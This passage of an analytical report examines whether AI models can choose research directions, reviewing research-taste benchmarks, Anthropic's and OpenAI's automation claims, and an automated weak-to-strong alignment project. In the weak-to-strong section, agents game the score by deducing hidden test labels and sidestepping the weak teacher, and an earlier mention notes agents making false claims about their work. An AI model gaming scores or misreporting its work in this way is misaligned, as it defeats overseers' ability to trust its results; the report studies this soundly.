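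The second study tested the ratings against what happened next. As *The Ideation-Execution Gap* describes, 43 researchers each received a random idea from the first study, 19 of them human and 24 AI, without being told which kind it was. They spent about 103 hours each on carrying it out and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. New reviewers, also blind to the source, then scored the results from 1 to 10:

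| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their final scores were lower on all of them. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, but it's less certain that the human ideas ended up better. The human ideas were significantly better overall if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but none of the final differences is significant if each project is counted once. Counting projects is safer because four or five reviews of the same paper aren't independent.

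Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 5.4 overall before execution, compared with 4.8 for the agent's top picks in the full 2024 study and 5.3 for the hand-picked ones. Their ratings were probably slightly generous, so a small drop was likely whatever the experiments showed, but this can't explain a drop of two points.

A better explanation is that the first reviewers often assumed the method would work. The second group could see whether it had, and noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly any of the first reviewers had mentioned. To save time and money, the researchers also replaced the human raters proposed in six AI ideas with automatic scoring, but the gap remained without those six. Scores before execution mostly correlated weakly with scores afterwards, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up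 less exciting than the others. A benchmark that scores unexecuted ideas by experts' enthusiasm could therefore reward the wrong ones.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, so these results are out of date for current models. *Ideation Arena* (2026) repeats the rating stage on a larger scale, with active researchers making over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had experts compare AI proposals with papers published in 2026, also blind. The AI proposals came closest to the papers on presentation and were furthest behind on expected success. This fits the 2025 result, although the papers had an advantage because failed ideas are seldom published. Neither study had people carry out the AI ideas, so it's unclear whether newer models have closed the gap between how good their ideas look and how well they work.

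### Agreement with experienced researchers

Judging ideas is a separate skill from writing them, and early models were bad at it. The best automatic judge that Si and colleagues tried matched the experts' ranking 53.3% of the time. It had picked the accepted paper from a pair of ICLR submissions 71.4% of the time, so its accuracy on finished papers didn't carry over to new proposals.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark for judging research ideas. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It first read 93 proposals by human researchers and inferred a question that might have motivated each. It then wrote three new proposals for each of the 45 questions on a final list, some of which people had written, for a total of 135.

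Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four researchers judged each set of three, first alone. They then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair:

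| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

After discussion, agreement across all judgements fell slightly, from 53% to 49%, which is what guessing would give. But the judgements that researchers still felt sure about afterwards matched other people's 68% of the time, so discussion seems to have made confidence a better guide to agreement. Conformity within a pair can't fully explain this, because the comparison is with two people who weren't in that conversation. However, the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

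The recorded discussions show why agreement was so low. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about how a technique or a future AI would behave, which is hard to settle without running an experiment. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

The final benchmark keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs, and 92 pairs built from 50 proposals remain. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked whether these scores favored the same proposal. Agreement was 77% over 85 pairs, and 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored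 both proposals.

The filters make the labels more reliable, but they also remove most of the difficult choices. A two-point difference on a five-point scale is large. A research group that has already thrown out its weak ideas has to choose between proposals of roughly equal quality, and a high score on *TASTE* wouldn't show that a model could help. The filters probably also remove many unusual proposals that researchers found hard to judge, and some of those may be the most valuable. One model wrote all the proposals, so the results may be weak evidence of how well a model judges human ideas. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experts could have agreed on judgments that were wrong.

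The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. The others, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 95% confidence intervals extend about ten points either side of each score, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. If 19 models guessed on 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60%.

There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than guessing. When it was allowed to reason for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored proposals one at a time. It was the only model to improve in both versions, but both used the same 92 pairs, so the two results are not independent.

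Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its 60% total implies it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. The 69% is arguably the more relevant figure here, since choosing between proposals for different questions is closer to deciding what to investigate.

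The comparison with researchers isn't quite even, because the researchers discussed their judgements with each other while each model worked alone. But the researchers spent only about half an hour on each set of three proposals, including the discussion. A careful expert with a day to read the literature might disagree with the labels more often than the researchers or the models did.

### Citations and later papers

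Another way to judge an idea is to wait and see how the research community responds to it. Baig and colleagues mention earlier work that measured research taste by how many citations papers received and how quickly. Citation velocity is the slope of a straight line fitted to a paper's running total of citations over time. A paper with 15, 30, 45 and 60 citations after three, six, nine and twelve months has a velocity of five citations a month.

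In a 2025 test, language models had to predict which of two papers would gain citations faster, based on a short description of each paper's idea without its results. The test used 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally poor at the task. All the papers already had at least 20 citations, which removed the obvious failures and made the task harder.

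Citation velocity partly measures usefulness, since researchers cite the methods they build on. But it also rises with a popular topic, a famous laboratory and good timing. Suppose one group releases a large set of chest X-rays when many others are training models on such images, and another group shows that two hospitals label borderline images differently. The first paper might get hundreds of citations in a year and the second a dozen, even if the second stops several hospitals from buying a model that won't work for them. A model may therefore predict citations well mainly by tracking what is in fashion.

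*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) replaces the single count with an index of seven measures, weighted by machine learning and calculated from publication records in six disciplines. Most models did better with tools for looking up bibliographic data. The data may have helped them judge the research, but the right answers came from similar data, so the models may have been partly reconstructing the index.

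Tests can also compare proposals with later papers without using those papers' citations. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026. A language model checked whether a proposal and a paper had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan, and rarer matches counted for more.

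Zhong and colleagues found that even the human papers from 2026 seldom matched one another, with matching scores between 10.5% and 13.9% depending on the area. The AI proposals averaged roughly 2%, or about 18% of the human level. They often shared a problem or motivation with a human paper but much less often shared an approach or plan. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't bring the AI up to the human level.

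The comparison with the human level favors the humans, because researchers who wrote the 2026 papers could read each other's work during the year and the agents couldn't. The score also may not measure taste. In one version for machine-learning systems, the oldest model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 5.95%, while the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored about 2.3%, possibly because vague proposals match more papers than precise ones do.

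Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *What Proves You Wrong*. They argue that comparing an idea with a later paper rewards a model for recovering the one path that researchers happened to take. Tests that hide a paper's follow-up experiments and ask models to predict them have the same problem. In one such test, on an AI safety paper, seven models together recovered only two of the seven hidden experiments, but several of their other proposals looked worth running.

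Zhong and colleagues partly answer the objection, because their experts also rated the proposals that matched no human paper. These proposals received the lowest ratings, so on average they seem to have been weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. There could still be a few excellent ideas among thousands of poor ones, and a research group only needs a few.

*HindSight* (2026) found that, among 200 AI ideas, those a language-model judge rated as more novel were less likely to match a later paper (a correlation of −0.29). The paper takes this to mean that such judges overvalue ideas that sound novel. That may be right, but an idea that really is far from what others are doing would also match no papers for a while.

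Wang and colleagues' benchmark doesn't use later papers. Every proposal must state in advance what observation would prove it wrong, and a judge compares the proposals in pairs. Four models wrote proposals from 200 sets of related papers, which gave 1,200 comparisons. The ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamplings of the data, mostly because some designed better tests and measures than others. In the hospital project, designing tests and measures corresponds to deciding what would count as an answer, which few other benchmarks leave to the model. However, a stable ranking doesn't show that the judge was right, and testable questions aren't always worth asking.

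### Hindsight about a research session

*When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether Claude models could suggest a better next step than a human researcher had taken. Anthropic looked through real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each of these moments and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the suggested step or the researcher's was better.

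Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic says that this isn't a like-for-like comparison between Claude and its researchers, so the results don't establish that Claude now has better research judgement than they do.

The problem is that Anthropic chose moments when the human had made a poor choice. If it had looked at the three weeks someone in the hospital project spent adjusting contrast for a gain of two cases per hundred, almost any other suggestion would have looked better in hindsight, including one picked at random from a list.

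A footnote gives the results of a check on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that this figure also holds for Mythos Preview, and that a share *f* of all decisions are detours while the rest are strong moves. The model's overall chance of winning is then

0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*)

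If one decision in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24% of the time. It would win half the time only if about 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours. Real sessions contain many ordinary decisions that fit neither category, and avoiding one long detour may outweigh several slightly worse steps elsewhere. The calculation therefore shows that the 64% can't be read as an average over research work, but it doesn't show that Claude's advice is useless.

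Another problem is that the judge has the outcome of only the human's step. Nobody tried the model's step, so it has no recorded failures. A judge that only followed the outcome would favour the model when the human's step went badly and the human when it went well, which is what Anthropic found. The check with 127 moments shows that the judge doesn't always favour another Claude model, but not that it can distinguish a good untried step from a merely plausible one.

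The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With that sample size, each figure is uncertain by about eight or nine points either way, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is unclear. The improvement concerns the next step in an investigation that a researcher had already chosen.

### Results of experiments as the answer

Whether an idea works is a more objective standard than whether experts like it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked language models which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On the 1,585 test pairs, OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. A system that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 other pairs got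 77% right, with the help of a tool for looking up related papers. All the test pairs were published after the training data for that system's base model ended.

On unpublished ideas, including some by an AI agent, its accuracy was 63.6%. The drop suggests that part of the 77% came from patterns specific to published work. The result still shows that models can learn some of this skill from past results. It is also close to the 65% to 67% that newer models achieved on pairs of candidate programs in Foster and colleagues' experiments.

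*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, to narrow down a list of ideas before anyone spends money on experiments. Both ideas in a pair serve the same research goal, so the model chooses only between methods. In other tests, models predict an experiment's numerical result or which training recipe will work best, according to the survey of related work in *rTaste* (2026).

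*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether a model can learn as results come in, which is a different skill from predicting a result once, and separates that skill from coding. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A fixed second model, Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor or five days have passed. This design is close to one that would compare a model's choice of experiments with an expert's while the same system carried them out.

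The eight tasks are unpublished problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or predicting human preferences. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same coder and the same limits, after being paid to read up on the field, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs for a score / computing time the model needs for the same score

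If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempts. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. Fable 5.1 averaged about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts.

This is strong evidence that a current model can choose experiments well. The near-chance scores on *TASTE* seem to conflict with it, but a *TasteVal* Researcher sees a score after each submission and can correct a bad guess, while a *TASTE* judge has one attempt and no data. Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model in the published *TASTE* results. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that they designed their tasks to be easy to verify with quick feedback, so the results may not apply as well elsewhere.

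Recent models have mostly become faster at reaching a good result, while their final results have improved more slowly. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas their final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 15 months since 2023. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of research taste includes the ability to pick interesting problems, but *TasteVal* sets the problem in advance and so measures only the experimental part.

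### What a short menu leaves out

In *TASTE* and the tests of predicting results, the model chooses between two ideas that someone else supplied. In the hospital project, a model might correctly prefer correcting for patients' age to adjusting the contrast, and never find out that the real problem was the labels. Having the model propose its own ideas removes this limitation, but the proposals then need a judge. *Ideation Arena* reports that 14 models tested as judges still disagreed with experts, particularly about feasibility.

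A forced choice also doesn't test whether the model would ever reject both ideas. *rTaste* cites evidence that language models are strongly biased towards approval when asked whether a proposal is sound. A model with this bias could still score well on pairs, because the format makes it reject one idea in each pair. In a laboratory, it might approve every project suggested, even when the best decision was to reject them all and keep looking.

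The chance of picking the best idea also falls quickly as the number of ideas grows, even if accuracy on pairs stays the same. Suppose a model chooses among eight ideas through a knockout tournament, which the best idea must win three comparisons to survive. If the model is right 77% of the time in each comparison, it picks the best idea with probability 0.77³, or about 46%. At 60% accuracy the figure is about 22%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With 64 ideas and six rounds, the figures are about 21% and 5%. Comparing an excellent idea with a hopeless one would be easier than this, but an agent that writes thousands of proposals would also need more rounds, and the best idea could be eliminated in any of them.

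## Who chose the question in laboratories' reports and claimed discoveries

AI companies also publish evidence from their own research, which is much less artificial than a benchmark because somebody needed the result. But there is usually no task statement or scoring rule to check, so readers have to work out who chose the problem, who defined success, who picked the approach and who decided when to stop.

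Announcements rarely make clear who chose the question. If a hospital said that an AI had "led" its pneumonia project, the AI might have noticed the missed cases by itself, or a radiologist might have told it to find out whether the two hospitals label borderline images differently, which would have given it most of the answer.

### The share of work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of four of the levels, and the hospital examples here are illustrations:

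| Level | What the AI does | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | An engineer retrains the model alone |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task, under close human direction | The engineer picks each experiment and the AI writes most of the code |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises | The engineer asks the AI to get the figure back to 90 and checks its work |
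| AL5 | The whole task, with no human involved | The AI notices the drop, decides to fix it, tests a solution and installs it |

Anthropic classified 26% of its AI R&D work as AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none of the work it measured was at AL5, so over 64% must have been at AL3.

In the hospital project, the first three decisions (the problem, the question and what would count as an answer) mostly pass from people to the AI between AL4 and AL5. At AL4, a person has already written the prompt. "Speed up this training program" leaves less open than "find out why this training run keeps crashing", and a very vague prompt could leave the AI to decide what deserves study. But the index could rise from 26% to 100% while people still chose every problem. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* makes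 this easy to miss, because "drives" suggests that Claude also chooses what to work on.

A single percentage also doesn't show which kinds of work Claude leads. Suppose writing code and running experiments make up 65% of a company's research work, and the AI leads 40% of that and nothing else. It then leads 26% of the research work (0.65 × 0.40) but none of the decisions about what to work on. A separate figure for those decisions would be far more informative.

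The percentage may also rise because researchers add new tasks. Suppose a researcher does ten tasks herself in February. In August she does the same ten and gives Claude four small analyses she would otherwise have skipped. Claude now leads 4 of 14 tasks, or 29%, though she still does all her old work herself. How much this affects the index depends on whether Anthropic counts all tasks equally or weights them by length or importance.

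### Claude rating Claude's work

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It says in its September post that it used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

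Fairly small rating errors could change the index considerably. If Claude led 15% of the work, and the rater wrongly credited it with leading 13% of the rest, the index would be 0.15 + 0.13 × 0.85, or about 26%.

But a constant error of that size can't explain the rise, because it would have produced a figure of at least 13% in February, when the index showed less than 1%. The increase is therefore better evidence than the level, unless the errors grew. They may have grown, because borderline cases were probably rarer in February, when Claude did less. Claude may also write more of the records now, and agents' accounts of their own work aren't always reliable, as the false claims in *Into the Unknown* showed.

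Work records also seem likely to omit the decisions that matter most here, those about which projects to pursue. A researcher who drops a project after a conversation over lunch may leave nothing in Slack, while the agent's thousand messages about the next project are all there. Having people rate a random sample of the same records would help with the rater's bias, but someone would still have to ask the researchers where each project came from to learn about unrecorded conversations.

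### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an October 2025 livestream that it was plausible the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it has reached the first goal. It defines a "research intern" as a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

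The definition covers only execution. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. So even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the system can set a research direction.

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than the company's research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. A person can hardly direct every step of that much work, so agents are presumably making more of the narrower decisions, such as which bug to look at first.

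But they still need help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, which is shorter than the few days in the definition of an intern. It would be useful to know what the interventions were, because granting access to a machine is very different from telling the agent that its hypothesis is wrong, though both may count as one intervention. Another AI system decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended work is probably overrepresented among the tasks left out, because its success is often hard to judge.

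OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using another Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens, the pieces of text a model writes.

This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but it is weak evidence by itself. Deciding to study the second hospital's labels takes one sentence, while the code for the study might take a thousand lines, so planning would be a tiny share of the text even if agents did all the planning. Combining the two Epoch AI schemes would give better evidence, since a company could then report the automation level for the deciding phase alone.

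### An outside assessment with most of the evidence removed

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. An outside organisation with access to a company's records could in principle find out who makes the decisions.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in this way. It found that human researchers remain in control and that most of the acceleration comes from their using AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model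 training on its own". METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

These conclusions are the best outside support for the companies' statements that people still set the direction, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

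The figure that got the most attention was the growth in benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, which since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. However, a laboratory would also speed up if people chose every experiment and agents ran them faster, so the acceleration is weak evidence about who chose the experiments.

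Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and it doesn't show who chose the questions, since a researcher could become 12 times as productive at testing her own ideas.

Spending records would avoid some of the problems with polls and AI raters. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of AI R&D spending, among other measures. If a company spent much more on computing and much less on staff, that would be a sign of automation that didn't depend on anyone's description of a task. But the shift wouldn't show who picked the projects either.

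### Nine agents on one alignment problem

Individual decisions are easier to examine in a single project than in claims about a whole company. The best documented project is the weak-to-strong project, in which Anthropic's agents recovered 97% of a performance gap and two researchers recovered 23%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiments, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises them.

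The problem is how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, a small model labelled which of two chat replies was better, and a larger model had to learn from those unreliable labels. The score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

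The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. With a weak teacher that is right 60% of the time and a ceiling of 80%, a new method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because the problem has a single objective measure of success.

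The 23% came from two researchers who spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents had a somewhat different task, since they could invent new methods and started with the researchers' code. They greatly improved on a week of human tuning, but the comparison doesn't show how far two people would have got with 800 hours and permission to try anything.

### Who chose the approach

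The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. The agents then came up with the specific methods.

Wen and colleagues also ran a second team of nine agents without these directions, which comes close to testing the effect of changing who sets the direction. The undirected team scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline, compared with 0.97 for the directed team. The undirected agents thus achieved roughly 60% of the directed team's improvement over the researchers' baseline, and the vague directions seem to have added most of the rest. With only one team in each condition, luck may account for part of the difference.

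The logs suggest why the directions helped. Claude sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods, and Wen and colleagues measured how widely the ideas were spread at each moment using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family *i*. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is about 3.2 bits. If seven of them work on self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and the other two on one other family each, H is about 1.0. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families like self-training, while the directed ones stayed spread out.

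Anthropic suggests, based on the project, that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, since agents could find by brute force what a researcher with good taste would have guessed. That seems plausible where a program can score every attempt. But running more experiments helps much less if they are all alike, and in this project people supplied much of the variety.

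The directions may not have needed any expertise, though. They were vague, and nine topics drawn at random from a textbook might have worked as well. The experiment didn't test random topics, so it can't separate the effect of good advice from the effect of starting the agents in different places.

In earlier development runs, the researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Agents that started from this pool did much worse. The ideas again clustered in a few areas, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Agents also did worse when people prescribed a fixed workflow. When left to plan for themselves, they ran tests that needed little compute before starting a full training run. Wen and colleagues say they haven't confirmed these observations at full scale.

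The agents in the shadow evaluations also used quick tests, and gave up too early because of them. One likely reason for the difference is that the weak-to-strong agents could get a score for any attempt, and if one dropped a good idea, eight others were still working.

### Who decided what counted as success

The researchers had chosen the scoring measure in advance, but they had to keep deciding which high scores were legitimate. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

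None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries. This required people to recognise that choosing the most common answer isn't a way for a weak model to supervise a strong one, even though it raises the PGR. People therefore couldn't finish deciding what would count as an answer before the agents started.

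The researchers next tested whether the methods also worked on mathematics and coding. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the score by half a point, which could be due to chance.

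The two accounts differ on which method was tested in production. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method in its summary. Wen and colleagues say it was one that estimates how likely each label is to be right, and they give it a PGR of 0.78, well below the top score. If they are right, nobody has reported a production test of the best method. They also suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences was too simple. The failure is therefore evidence that a high PGR on small models doesn't guarantee a useful method, but only weak evidence that the agents' best ideas are useless at scale.

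Someone also had to decide to look at production models next. The agents' score was measured on small models, so a better choice of where else to test their methods would not have raised it.

### A disputed enzyme discovery

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen says that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

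Both accounts could be accurate. "Helped discover" is consistent with a long period of earlier human work, and a group can study an enzyme system for years without finding what makes it novel. The dispute is about how much of the discovery was in the material the group shared.

Suppose two radiologists in the hospital project have spent four years comparing how the hospitals label borderline images. They give Claude their tables, and Claude replies that labelling explains the missed cases. If the tables already stated that conclusion, Claude has repeated it, but if the radiologists had blamed the scanner, Claude has contributed a hypothesis, possibly an important one. In both cases, the radiologists chose to study the labels, and without that decision Claude would have had nothing to interpret.

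By the Copenhagen group's account, people chose the problem well before Claude became involved. Whether Claude chose the explanation or the decisive test depends on what the group knew and when, which dated laboratory notes and full conversation records could show. Rerunning the model without the group's findings would also help, but a failure would need careful interpretation because a human biologist without the data would probably fail too.

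The usual protection against contamination, testing on unpublished results, wouldn't have caught this. Such results can't be in the training data or on the web, but a scientist can still type them into the prompt.

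## Whether strong execution scores imply an ability to set direction

An agent that replicates papers, does well in contests and finishes long tasks has shown that it can carry out given tasks. Many people infer that it could also decide what to investigate, or will soon be able to. The four main arguments for this inference are all partly right.

### Do better coders make better judges?

If execution and judgement improve together, a coding score could predict judgement without measuring it. The best evidence that they do comes from *TasteVal*, the test of designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' compute multipliers with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, and the results lie close to the fitted line. Anthropic suggests that models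 may fail at research taste in general for a time and then get good at it, as they did with explaining jokes.

*TasteVal* normally gives the model both the problem and a clear measure of success. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the measure, so the models had to guess what would make a good submission. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the human experts in the comparison still had the measure, which makes the models look worse. But the drop would make sense if much of the models' skill lay in using a score someone else had defined.

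General ability seems to be an even weaker predictor of how well a model chooses between proposals. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the leaders on agentic benchmarks but scored near chance on *TASTE*, though that test is small.

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested judgement within a task. They collected 502 forks from records of agents' work. Each fork is a point where the work could have gone in two directions and the record shows which turned out better. Most come from software engineering, and 112 from machine-learning research. The model sees only the work before the fork and must pick the better direction both times when the options are shown in each order, so guessing earns 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

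Across 11 models, these scores correlated at 0.63 with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The coding score accounts for about 39% of the variation in judgement scores. With so few models, the true correlation could be from about 0.05 to 0.9. The four models with the highest coding scores were within 4 points of one another on the coding test but spanned 10.7 points on the forks.

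GPT-5.6 Sol was thus the best model at choosing a direction within a task, but it performed close to chance when comparing whole proposals. Although the two tests differ in many ways, judgement doesn't seem to be a single ability that a coding score could track.

*rTaste* reports similar results for newer models. Each model read recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, choosing the questions itself. Three language models reviewed the proposals. They rated about 60% of GPT-6 Astra's as both non-obvious and going beyond the original paper, but only about 15% of those from Opus 5.5, the best model on *TasteVal*. It isn't clear whose proposals were better, because the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments. Still, Opus 5.5 mostly stayed close to the original paper when it could choose its own target,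 even though it was the best model at reaching a fixed one.

Researchers disagree about which part of direction-setting lags. Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble deciding how to pursue a problem than knowing what to work on, while Anthropic thinks Claude can supply the method but struggles to choose the goal. Both could be partly right, because sharing a research community's interests is a fairly weak test of knowing what to work on.

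Even a perfect correlation between execution scores and the ability to set direction would show only that the best coder is also the best at setting direction. That model might still not be good enough at it to rely on.

### Do good steps add up to a good project?

Anthropic describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next, so it tested whether Claude could improve on its researchers' choices of next step. If a project is only a series of such decisions, an agent that keeps making good ones can direct it.

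Some investigations do work like this. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

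Every test in that investigation gave a quick answer, and the question stayed the same. Pan and colleagues found that models choose much worse when the answer comes late. The 14 models they tested averaged 62.3% accuracy when a decisive fact was already in the record at the time of the choice, but 21.0%, no better than guessing, when the evidence appeared only after further work. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason for longer changed its overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Some of the choices that depended on later evidence may have been impossible for anyone to predict, but a person directing research has to make such choices anyway.

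Sensible steps can also add up to a bad project, as in the hospital group's three weeks of adjusting contrast. Each morning, another contrast run would have cost a few dollars and might have caught one more case, while having radiologists relabel images would have taken a week and shown nothing until the end. If the group considered only the next step, it could choose the contrast run every morning. To stop, it would have to compare the whole line of work with one it hadn't started.

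Tests of single steps only partly measure whether a model can tell when to abandon a line of work. Some of the choices in Pan and colleagues' test came from runs in which an agent had switched approaches, and models did worse on these than on the rest. But both options were always ways of doing the same task, so models could never choose to drop the question. The two agents in the shadow evaluations could have started over, but Kirgis and colleagues found that neither really did.

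### When trying everything works

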